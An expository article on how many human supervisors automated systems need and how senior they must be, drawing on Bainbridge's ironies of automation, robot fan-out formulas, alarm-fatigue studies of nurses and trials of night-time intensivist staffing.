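# Staffing density and senior oversight in highly automated environments

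## Why automation changes how many supervisors are needed and how senior they must be

Staffing density is the number of human supervisors on duty relative to the machines, patients or tasks they watch. It matters most where machines do nearly all the routine work, as in a refinery control room, an airliner cockpit or a centre that helps driverless taxis when they get stuck. Few people work there, and they have little manual work for much of a shift. They watch displays, answer alarms and step in when something fails. Psychologists and engineers have studied this kind of work since the mid-twentieth century, mostly under the name "human factors". The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human input in between. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which draws on research about human organisations to plan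 how people might delegate work to AI, treats it as crucial to find out how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue.

After a job is automated, the people who remain are there mainly for the hours when the machine fails. Normal operation gives little indication of how many people a failure will require or how skilled they must be. Employers who automate a job usually expect to need fewer people afterwards, and perhaps less experienced ones, and they are sometimes right.

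### Terms

The supervision ratio is how many machines, patients or tasks one supervisor covers at once. If four operators watch 40 machines, the ratio is ten to one. Raising the ratio lowers the staffing density. A similar idea in management is "span of control", the limit on how many subordinates one manager can direct. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that the best span depends on the goal, the field and how much an organisation will pay for reliability.

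Senior oversight is supervision by people with more training, experience or formal authority than the front-line operator. A supervisor often has all three, but not always. For example, a shift manager may have the authority to shut down a plant but know less about a particular pump than the technician beside it.

Correcting a failure means noticing that something has gone wrong, working out what it is, and fixing it in time. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements*, a guide for industrial plants, describes an assessment built on the same three steps: detect, diagnose and recover. The assessment originated with Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had noticed chemical sites shrinking their operating teams and feared that the smaller teams would lose control in an emergency. The method in HSE's *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements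 for process operations* (2001) flags a team that is too small to control its process, but does not calculate how many people are needed. This limit is typical of the field, because it is much easier to show that a given team would fail in a given emergency than to derive the right team size from first principles.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what automation does to the remaining staff. It deals mainly with process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system, but cannot work out how to automate everything. The operator therefore keeps whatever is left, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought much about supporting. In practice, these tasks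 are of two kinds: checking that the automatic system is working and, if it is not, either taking over or calling someone more experienced.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new output level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly. A novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Physical skills fade without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years watching an automated process may now handle it like a novice. Yet operators are likely to take over when something is wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Bainbridge concludes that the operator should then be more skilled and less heavily loaded than average. But automation erodes the operator's skill, and the failure itself adds to the load.

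Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If so, a company that cuts its staff soon after automating may see no harm for years, because the people it kept learned the job by running the process manually.

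An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller has not had that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge argues that monitoring an automated system is close to impossible for a person. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display that rarely changes. The system therefore needs an automatic alarm, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The plant's owners also installed the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes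 more into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Calling a supervisor does not solve the problem either. Bainbridge points out that the supervisor will be unable to take over without having reviewed the relevant knowledge or practised the crucial skills. Seniority does not keep those skills current, which counts against any plan in which a junior person monitors the system and a senior person who has not used the controls in years is on call to take over.

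Bainbridge's remedies concern practice and design more than headcount. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

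Bainbridge reasoned from earlier experiments and experience in plants, but did not measure how fast skills fade in a control room and offered no staffing figure. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reached much the same diagnosis in *The Human Side of Automation*, a survey of the research for the US Army's air defence units. They sorted the problems of supervising automation into skill decay and loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's irony to the human factors profession. It argues that the profession treats variation in how people work as a liability to be controlled through training, procedures, design and automation, although few of those remedies would work without people's capacity to adapt. On that view, an employer who provides only enough staff to carry out the written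 procedures will have too few.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise, given how long each runs alone and how long each intervention takes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it for people controlling several robots. They began with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is the time per intervention divided by the length of the whole cycle of running alone and being helped. Fan-out is one divided by that share:

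fan-out = (time running alone + time per intervention) / time per intervention

A machine that runs alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of help takes up a tenth of one person's time over each 30-minute cycle, so one person can supervise ten such machines. If the machine ran alone for 57 minutes, one person could supervise 20. If the supervisor instead finished each intervention in a minute and a half, one person could supervise 19 without any improvement in the machine.

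A supervisor could handle at most ten of these machines, and only if the machines needed help strictly in turn and the supervisor was busy every minute of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Limiting the supervisor's busy time to 70% lowers the maximum from ten machines to seven.

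Cummings and Mitchell then added waiting time to the formula. A machine in trouble may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem. Both delays lengthen the time it takes to resolve the problem. If each of the machines above waited six minutes on average before its three minutes of help, the fan-out would be 27 divided by 9, plus 1, which is four. In a simulation where one operator supervised several military drones, including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest source of delay was the operator's loss of situation awareness. More automation shortened the wait for a busy operator but did not eliminate delays from unnoticed problems, and the cut was still 36% for highly automated drones whose operator dealt only with exceptions.

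The time per intervention also varies. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) divides it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing and recalling take longer with more robots, so the divisor in the formula grows as a manager adds machines. Olsen and Wood also tried to measure how long robots could run alone by leaving simulated ones until they got stuck. The figures were too high because real users stepped in sooner, some because they saw a dead end ahead and others because they did not trust the robot to get out of small difficulties. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) builds this into a new formula by separating how long a robot can run alone from how long the person thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common older formulas both overestimated fan-out. In the new model, the shortfall comes from the person's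 misjudgement, and the further their estimate is from the robot's true ability, the fewer robots they manage in practice. A manufacturer's figure for unattended running time is therefore of limited use for staffing until somebody has watched people use the machine.

How often a machine needs a person also depends on how much authority it has. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At one step the computer acts only if the operator approves, at the next it gives the operator a limited time to veto, and at the third it acts first and reports afterwards. Each move up the scale reduces the number of requests the supervisor must handle but makes it more likely that the supervisor learns of a mistake too late. Asking for approval every time can cause approval fatigue, a decline in attention among people who must repeatedly approve a machine's actions.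 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this fatigue among users of AI agents.

Greater independence also does not always reduce the demand on people. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models many agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent with plenty of other work loses little by waiting for an answer, so it may ask the person sooner instead of searching the records. In this model, extra independent work can therefore increase the load on the person, whereas the simple fan-out formula predicts a decrease.

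### Why an average misleads

Fan-out is based on averages, and a team that is large enough on average can be far too small in a particular hour. Suppose a fleet of machines sends 60 requests for help an hour, and each takes a supervisor three minutes. That is 180 minutes of work for every hour. Four supervisors have 240 minutes between them, so they are busy 75% of the time, slightly above the level at which Cummings and Mitchell would expect trouble.

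Requests bunch up even on a normal day. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and handling times vary around their average, about half of requests would find all four supervisors busy. The average wait would still be only a minute and a half, because a supervisor soon becomes free. If each supervisor instead handled a separate quarter of the fleet and could not help the others, the average wait would rise to nine minutes with the same staffing density.

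If requests then triple to 180 an hour, four supervisors working without a pause can finish only 80, so the queue grows by 100 every hour. After one hour, a new request has 100 others ahead of it and will wait an hour and a quarter. If demand then falls back to 60, the team can reduce the backlog by only 20 requests an hour and needs five more hours to clear it. Keeping pace with the surge would have taken nine supervisors, and keeping them no busier than the four normally are would have taken 12. A manager who looked only at the day's averages would see 65 requests an hour and a team busy 81% of the time, and might not notice the overload.

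Demand could realistically triple because machines of one kind tend to fail together. In a demand surge, many machines need help at once because of a shared cause, such as a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update. The queueing model assumes that requests are independent, which is untrue during such a surge. Human Factors 101's *Staffing levels & Workload*, a guide by a former HSE inspector, tells employers not to base staffing on normal workloads alone and to estimate peak and emergency workloads before they remove any posts. Staffing for the peak is expensive, because eight of the 12 supervisors would have nothing to do in most hours, and by Bainbridge's argument they would be losing their skills while they waited.

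### Why most alarms for rare faults are false

Some alarms are non-actionable, meaning they require no intervention, either because they are false or because they are true but unimportant. When a fault is rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms.

Take 100,000 checks, of which 100 involve a real fault. A detector that catches 99% of faults finds 99 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,900 healthy cases, it raises 4,995 false alarms. The supervisor receives about 5,100 alarms, of which 2% are real. At three minutes each they would take 255 hours to investigate, for the sake of 99 faults. Improving the catch rate to a perfect 100% would add one real alarm and leave the proportion where it was. What helps is lowering the rate of wrong flags:

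| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Share that are real | Hours to investigate at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,094 | 2% | 255 |
| 1% | 1,098 | 9% | 55 |
| 0.1% | 199 | 50% | 10 |

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this arithmetic to computer security. Axelsson considered a small office network with a million log records and perhaps two break-in attempts a day, watched by one security officer who has other duties. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that missed nothing could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, but studies of power stations and other plants suggested that most operators lose faith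 in a device well before half its alarms are false. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba made the same argument about warnings in cars, since drivers very rarely come close to a crash.

Designers can always reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more real faults. Where a missed fault may kill someone, designers tend to accept the false alarms. Supervisors lose time to them and eventually develop alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response after exposure to many alarms that require no action. Researchers have measured this effect at hospital bedsides.

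### Automation complacency

Reliable automation brings a different risk, automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that this impairs performance. They had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in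 reliability.

When watching the system was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how the routine behaved. This seems to conflict with Bainbridge's claim that people cannot sustain such watching, but the sessions lasted 30 minutes, which is within the half hour Bainbridge allowed, and an industrial shift lasts many times longer. The result is evidence against assigning many machines to one supervisor, because someone who supervises ten machines always has nine others to attend to, and complacency appeared only when people had other things to do.

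Reducing supervisors' other duties is more practical than varying the machine's reliability, which the experiment might seem to support, but it requires more supervisors for each machine. No employer would install a worse machine to keep its staff alert. Bainbridge had already considered and rejected artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system.

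### Numbers and seniority

Adding supervisors shortens a queue, but it does not necessarily improve diagnosis, and it does not restore skills that the whole team has lost. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same limit where AI agents work faster than people can review them. Reviewers first run short of attention, and over time they may lose the knowledge they need to judge the work at all. A senior person may recognise a fault that a junior one has never seen, or have the authority to stop a process when stopping is expensive. But senior people are few and often somewhere else when the trouble starts, and one who arrives late has to catch up on the state of the process before they can help.

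Employers often change the number and the seniority of their staff in the same reorganisation, which makes the two effects hard to separate afterwards. Human Factors 101 lists the loss of a check on errors among the risks of having fewer supervisors. That loss could occur because fewer people are checking or because the person removed was the most experienced. Hospital wards, cockpits and fleets of AI agents therefore all raise the questions of how having fewer supervisors affects the correction of failures and what seniority adds that an extra person would not.

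## Nurses and bedside alarms in a children's hospital

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. A nurse with several patients is often in another room when the alarm sounds and must decide whether to leave one patient to check on another. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributor to serious alarm-related incidents. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, pointed out that there was little hospital evidence that alarm fatigue existed. They looked for it at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia by putting cameras in patients' rooms and timing how long nurses took to respond to alarms.

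### The 2015 study

The researchers filmed 36 nurses and 40 children. Half the children had heart or lung failure and were in intensive care, where a nurse typically had one or two patients. The other half were on a general medical ward, where a nurse had two to four. Up to six small cameras per room covered the child, the monitor's display and every door or window through which staff could look in. The researchers measured response time only for alarms that sounded when no clinician was there, from the start of the alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in. Most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor", not the reason for the alarm.

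The cameras recorded 5,070 alarms in 210 hours. One child's monitor produced 1,430 of them in five hours, nearly five a minute, and the researchers left that child out of the analysis. They counted an alarm as actionable if it accurately reflected the child's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Excluding alarms for technical faults, 87.1% of alarms in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward were non-actionable.

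Alarms that needed no action had different causes in intensive care and on the ward. In intensive care, three-quarters of alarms were correct, so most of those that needed no action reported real but unimportant changes. Heart-rate alarms were correct 95% of the time, but only 1% needed action. On the ward, only 39% of alarms were correct, and oxygen alarms, the most common kind, were correct about a quarter of the time. A better sensor would help more on the ward. In intensive care, even a perfect sensor would still trigger alarms for harmless changes unless someone also adjusted the alarm limits.

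To test for alarm fatigue, the researchers counted the non-actionable alarms each child had in the two hours before a given alarm and sorted the counts into three groups. Counts up to 29 were low to average, typical of the half of patients with fewer alarms. Counts from 30 to 79 were elevated, and only the top 5% of patients reached 80 or more. Only 647 alarms could be included because each needed two hours of earlier video.

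| Setting | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Minutes until nurses had answered half | Minutes until nurses had answered 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

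In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold between the lowest group and the highest. On the ward, the median barely changed and was shortest in the highest group, but the slowest responses became slower. Nurses there took 25 minutes to answer 90% of alarms in the lowest group and more than an hour in the highest. A ward manager who tracked only the median would have missed this. A regression put the overall rise in response time at about threefold in intensive care and twofold on the ward. In both settings, the lowest group differed significantly from each of the others, but the difference between the middle and highest groups could have been due to chance.

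The study's main weakness is that its sample was too small to adjust for workload or any other characteristic of the nurses and patients. A child whose monitor alarms constantly may be on a busier ward that afternoon, with a nurse who cannot leave another patient. The researchers also approached nurses with high-alarm patients first, and filmed only during the day on weekdays. The nurses knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of them. Bonafide and colleagues concluded only that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern, and called for a larger study that took workload into account.

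### The 2017 study

Bonafide's group published that larger study in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2017. According to CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary by the hospital's own research arm, the group filmed 100 children and 38 nurses on one inpatient unit for 551 hours. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or about one in 235 alarms and one for every 11 hours of video.

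At this rate each child's monitor alarmed about 21 times an hour. A nurse with two such children would get about 43 alarms an hour, and spending one minute on each would take 71% of the nurse's time. Cummings and Mitchell reported that operators perform worse when they are busy more than roughly that share of the time, and the 71% doesn't include the nurse's other work. Some alarms would sound while the nurse was already in the room, but it is still hard to see how anyone could answer all of them promptly and also care for the children.

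With more data, the group could estimate the effects of several factors together. They used an accelerated failure-time model, a kind of regression in which each factor lengthens or shortens the time until a response while the others stay constant. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) and Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* give these comparisons:

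| Factor | Faster response (minutes) | Slower response (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's patients | One: 3.5 | Two or more: 10.6 |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 | A year or more: 8.8 |
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 | Any other: 10.4 |
| Type of patient | Complex care: 5.3 | General paediatrics: 11.1 |
| Earlier alarm that needed intervention | Yes: 5.5 | No: 10.7 |
| Family at the bedside | Absent: 6.3 | Present: 11.7 |

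Nurses also became a little slower with each hour of the shift. But Healio reports that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours, which was the subject of the 2015 study, made no difference to response time. The earlier association on the ward therefore probably came at least partly from something the first study could not adjust for. The second study did not film in intensive care, so it does not contradict the earlier result there, but that result is based on only 219 alarms and nobody adjusted it for workload.

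Alarm fatigue might still build up more slowly, over a whole shift or a career, which would fit the effects of shift hours and experience. But both effects have other explanations. A nurse in the eighth hour of a shift is tired for many reasons besides alarms, and has also had eight hours to learn which child's sensor slips off when the child moves.

The finding most relevant to staffing density is that nurses with one patient responded three times as fast as nurses with two or more, presumably in part because they had no other patient to attend to. However, hospitals tend to give a child a dedicated nurse when they are worried about that child, and a worried nurse would hurry anyway. The model's adjustments may not have removed this effect. The comparison also puts all nurses with two or more patients in one group, so it does not show whether going from four patients per nurse to three would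 help.

### Whether experienced nurses are worse

Nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond to alarms as newer nurses, which suggests that response speed alone is a poor measure of a good nurse.

However, nurses answered actionable alarms in about a minute on average, compared with a median of more than ten minutes for alarms overall. This suggests they had not stopped listening, which would have slowed their response to both. In HealthDay's *Nurse, What's Taking So Long?* (2017), Bonafide says of the nurses that "their intuition was correct", and the researchers report that slow responses put none of the 100 children in danger. Healio quotes the group's theory that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. Most of the factors in the table fit this theory. For example, a child who has already needed help that day is more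 likely to need it again, and a parent at the bedside can call out if something looks wrong.

Nurses also seem to weigh how bad it would be to ignore a real alarm. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, even though such alarms can be unreliable. All five alarms for critical rhythms recorded in the 2015 study were false.

On this reading, a new nurse hurries because they cannot yet tell which alarms matter. Checking nearly every alarm is safe for the child whose alarm is sounding, but it takes time from the nurse's other patients. An experienced nurse who finishes giving a medicine before checking a doubtful alarm may be providing better care.

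The evidence for this is weaker than Bonafide implied. The 38 nurses had only 50 actionable alarms among them, far too few to show whether experienced nurses responded to these alarms faster or slower than new ones. Even if none of the 50 responses came dangerously late, the true rate of dangerous delays could be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The monitor may also have helped. Marjorie Funk, a nursing professor at Yale who praised the study, told HealthDay that alarms for serious events sound different.

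Assuming the second study kept the 2015 definition, that definition is also somewhat circular, because the nurse's response time can affect whether an alarm counts as actionable. An alarm is actionable if a nurse arrives within a minute and clears the child's airway, but if the nurse arrives after ten minutes and the child has recovered, a reviewer may conclude that nothing needed doing. To prevent this, the 2015 definition included alarms that should have led to action, but reviewers had to judge that from video.

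Nursing researchers Azizeh Sowan and Charles Reed were much less reassured. In a commentary published with the study, quoted by Fierce Healthcare, they called the response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital and expected worse at hospitals with fewer resources.

Nurses elsewhere are also selective about which alarms they answer. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) monitored ten infants in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit for about 2,400 hours and logged almost 6,000 alarms of the highest priority. When the nurse was outside the room, someone came within 90 seconds for only 26% of these alarms. Nurses were more likely to come for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and the longer an alarm went on, the more likely they were to come. They responded faster to unstable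 infants and more slowly to chronically ill ones. Three-quarters of the nurses who answered the accompanying questionnaire had worked in neonatal intensive care for more than ten years.

However, good judgement may not be enough for patients this fragile. Joshi and colleagues cite research on infants born at 27 weeks or earlier that links spells of low oxygen longer than 60 seconds to death and later disability. For these infants, the one-minute average from Philadelphia could be too slow.

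Timing nurses' responses to actionable alarms alone would resolve much of this uncertainty, but collecting 400 such alarms would take about 4,400 hours of video at the rate observed in Philadelphia.

### Reducing the number of alarms

Hospitals can also reduce the number of alarms nurses have to judge, most simply by fitting the alarm limits to the patient. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of work in intensive care, cites a study by Clemenson and Tellson in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by about 15% cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43%. The review also advises caution about findings of this kind.

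If the Philadelphia unit had achieved the full 43% reduction, a nurse with two monitored children would have had about 24 alarms an hour instead of 43. To get the same relief by hiring, the unit would have needed about 75% more nurses. Nurses would have had more time, but only 50 of about 6,700 alarms would have been actionable. Because more than 99% would still have required no action, nurses would have had nearly as much reason to doubt any particular alarm.

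Monitors can also be set to wait a few seconds before sounding, in case the reading recovers. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a unit where 94% of oxygen alarms were lower-priority and two-thirds of those stopped without anyone silencing them. The monitor's records did not show whether the infant had recovered unaided or a nurse had turned up the oxygen, and a delay is harmless only in the first case. A study from Kenya, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, suggests that adjusting limits and delays could bring even busy neonatal units below ten alarms a day. It also cites analyses in which adjusted delays did not compromise the monitoring of emergencies.

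The Dutch unit shows how little room there can be to delay alarms further. Its monitors already waited ten seconds before sounding a low-oxygen alarm. Waiting another ten seconds would have eliminated about half of these alarms, which lasted ten seconds or less, but it would also have used up a sixth of the minute after which low oxygen may do lasting harm. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of digital systems in hospitals, argues that having fewer alarms is not enough if important ones come late or if nurses have to monitor patients manually instead.

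Doctors regard continuous oxygen monitoring as overuse in children with bronchiolitis, a common viral illness, who are not receiving extra oxygen. *Sustainment of continuous pulse oximetry deimplementation* (2023) followed six hospitals that tried to stop the practice by educating staff and giving them regular feedback on their monitoring. Across 2,053 observations, every hospital reduced its overuse. A larger trial is comparing ways to reduce this overuse, and Montefiore Einstein's *Eliminating Monitor Overuse Trial (EMO Trial)* gave August 2026 as its expected completion date.

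Hospitals have also changed who may adjust alarm limits. In Israel, most hospitals reserved that authority for doctors, although nurses spend far more time at the bedside. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, studied two intensive care units in one hospital that trained nurses to set the limits themselves. Observers recorded whether anyone reacted to each monitor alarm, even with a glance. In the children's unit, the share of alarms that drew a reaction rose from 65% to 69%, which could easily be chance. The abstract lists the adult unit's share as unchanged at 50%, but the detailed results show a significant fall from 64% to 45%.

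Ron and colleagues suggest that nurses were setting priorities more deliberately, since they glanced at monitors more often and walked to the bedside less. This is the same defence as in Philadelphia, but it is weaker here because the observers had already excluded alarms they judged non-actionable. But the two rounds of observation were about a year and a half apart and there was no comparison unit, so the fall may be unrelated to the new authority. The study does not support the idea that moving a decision from senior to front-line staff speeds up responses, though the move may have other benefits.

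A cheaper measure, a laminated checklist, did better in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put the checklist under every monitor in an Istanbul intensive care unit for 15 days. Average response times fell from 43 to 35 seconds for the lowest-priority alarms, from 36 to 30 for the middle ones and from 13 to 10 for the most urgent. Response times barely changed in three comparison units, but those units had no urgent alarms. The nurses stayed in their existing units, so any other change in the one treated unit could also explain the result, and 15 days is too short to show whether nurses keep reading a checklist.

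In that study, each extra year of experience raised a nurse's odds of improving by about 6%. This is at least mild evidence against the idea that experience makes nurses careless about alarms. But the nurses in the treated unit were 25 years old on average, so few can have been very senior.

*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and did not find that programmes that combine several measures outperform those that use only one. It also found little direct evidence on whether improvements last.

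### Questionnaires about alarm fatigue

Much of the recent research relies on surveys of how nurses feel about alarms instead of timing their responses. Surveys are cheaper than filming, but they are a poor guide to how well nurses respond. Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70 nurses in Munich for *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, and note that there is still no gold standard for measuring alarm fatigue. Their questionnaire runs from 0 to 36, and the average score was 17.7, which they describe as moderate to high. But four of its nine questions are about how the ward is run (such as whether staff regularly adjust alarm limits), and those four contributed nearly eight of the 17.7 points. A well-rested nurse on a badly organised ward could therefore score as fatigued. Answers to those four questions were also only loosely consistent with one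 another.

The Munich survey found no significant difference by experience, but this does not clearly contradict the Philadelphia result because only six of the nurses compared had a year's experience or less. The more experienced group scored about three points higher, and with so few juniors the true difference could plausibly range from eight points higher to nearly two points lower.

Likos and Tanrıkulu (2026), in *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, surveyed 175 neonatal and paediatric intensive care nurses in Türkiye. Nurses with higher alarm fatigue scores were more likely to blame missed care on shortages of staff or equipment and on poor communication. The link was weak, with fatigue accounting for 4% to 7% of the variation in those answers. The nurses rated both their own fatigue and the reasons for missed care, so general unhappiness at work could have raised both scores.

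What staff reported about alarm responses sometimes differed from what researchers observed. In the Israeli children's unit, the share of staff who said that colleagues responded quickly to alarms rose from 42% to 70%, but the observed response rate barely changed. Many of the Dutch nurses said they responded faster when parents were in the room, while the Philadelphia video recordings showed nurses taking almost twice as long with parents present. Both could be true because the hospitals differ, but relying on the questionnaire alone would be unwise.

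Opinions about staffing also depend on whom researchers ask. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira (2026) found that 21% of nurses at a Brazilian hospital thought nursing staff levels were inadequate, compared with 3% of the nursing technicians who worked with them. The Dutch nurses said the number of infants in their care did not affect their alarm fatigue. In Philadelphia, the number of patients per nurse was associated with one of the largest differences in response time.

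## Senior doctors in intensive care and operating rooms

A nurse who answers an alarm and finds a patient getting worse will usually call a doctor. In an American teaching hospital, that doctor is often a resident, who has a medical degree but is still training in a specialty. The senior doctor in intensive care is the intensivist, a specialist who has finished that training. Monitors track every patient in the unit, and nurses and residents are already there to respond, so it is not obvious how much an extra intensivist adds.

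How much an intensivist can help depends partly on where they are. A senior doctor who is present in the unit can notice a problem that nobody has reported. One who is on call is elsewhere, often at home, and hears about a problem only when a junior recognises it and decides to telephone. Advice given over the telephone can then improve the diagnosis or treatment. A remote senior doctor follows patients through a video link and their records, either around the clock or at set times, but cannot insert a breathing tube, so someone at the bedside needs that skill. A doctor on call may remain in charge of the patient, while a remote one may only be able to advise.

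### Intensivists on site at night

*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) summarises a study by Wallace, Angus and colleagues (2012) of records from 49 American intensive care units, some of which had an intensivist in the hospital at night. In the 22 units where intensivists did not routinely care for patients during the day, those with a night intensivist had lower risk-adjusted death rates. In the other 27, where an intensivist had to be involved in each patient's care by day, units with a night intensivist did not have lower risk-adjusted death rates.

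This pattern makes sense if an intensivist's main contribution is a good plan. A patient who has seen an intensivist during the day already has a plan, and the night staff mostly need to carry it out. If no intensivist sees the patient during the day, a night intensivist may be the only one who does.

However, the finding for units with strong daytime cover is based on few units. *Nighttime intensivist staffing and the timing of death among ICU decedents*, a later study of the same group of units, shows that only six of the 27 had night intensivists. The odds ratio for death was 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.84), so the data were compatible with anything from a 37% reduction in the odds of death to an 84% increase. Also, 20 of the 21 units without night intensivists had a full-time medical director, compared with two of the six units with night intensivists. A good director might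 have made up for the missing night specialist and so hidden a real benefit of night staffing.

Kerlin and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the night staffing from week to week in a single 24-bed unit at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. Two teams ran the unit by day, each with an intensivist, a fellow (a doctor training in intensive care) and six residents. Three residents stayed overnight, and most nurses had two patients each. For a year, apart from the winter holidays, the researchers randomly chose the weeks in which an intensivist was also on site from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. and took charge of all the patients. In the other weeks, the daytime intensivists and fellows kept that responsibility overnight and were available by telephone.

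During the weeks when senior doctors were on call by telephone, the unit still expected residents to discuss every new admission and critical event with a fellow or intensivist within an hour. The trial therefore compared a senior doctor on site with one on call, and its result cannot be applied to a unit that has neither.

The analysis covered 1,598 patients, 820 of whom arrived on a night with an intensivist on site:

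| Outcome | Intensivist on site | Intensivist on the telephone | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of leaving intensive care | – | – | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) |
| Died in intensive care | 19% | 18% | 1.07 (0.90–1.28) |
| Died in hospital | 25% | 23% | 1.08 (0.93–1.25) |
| Went home from hospital | 39% | 40% | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |
| Back in intensive care within 48 hours | 5% | 3% | 1.56 (0.84–2.89) |

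A ratio above 1 for the rate of leaving would have meant shorter stays with an intensivist on site. The upper limit of 1.09 rules out all but a small gain. The result for deaths is less conclusive. About 18 in every 100 patients in the telephone group died in intensive care, and the interval ranges from two fewer deaths per 100 patients, which many hospitals would pay for, to five more.

Kerlin and colleagues also found that the intensivist made no clear difference to length of stay for the patients most likely to benefit, those admitted at night (61% of the total) and the sickest. The effect on stay also did not change when the residents were least experienced and a senior colleague would be expected to help most. That comparison is weak because the inexperienced period lasted only about ten weeks.

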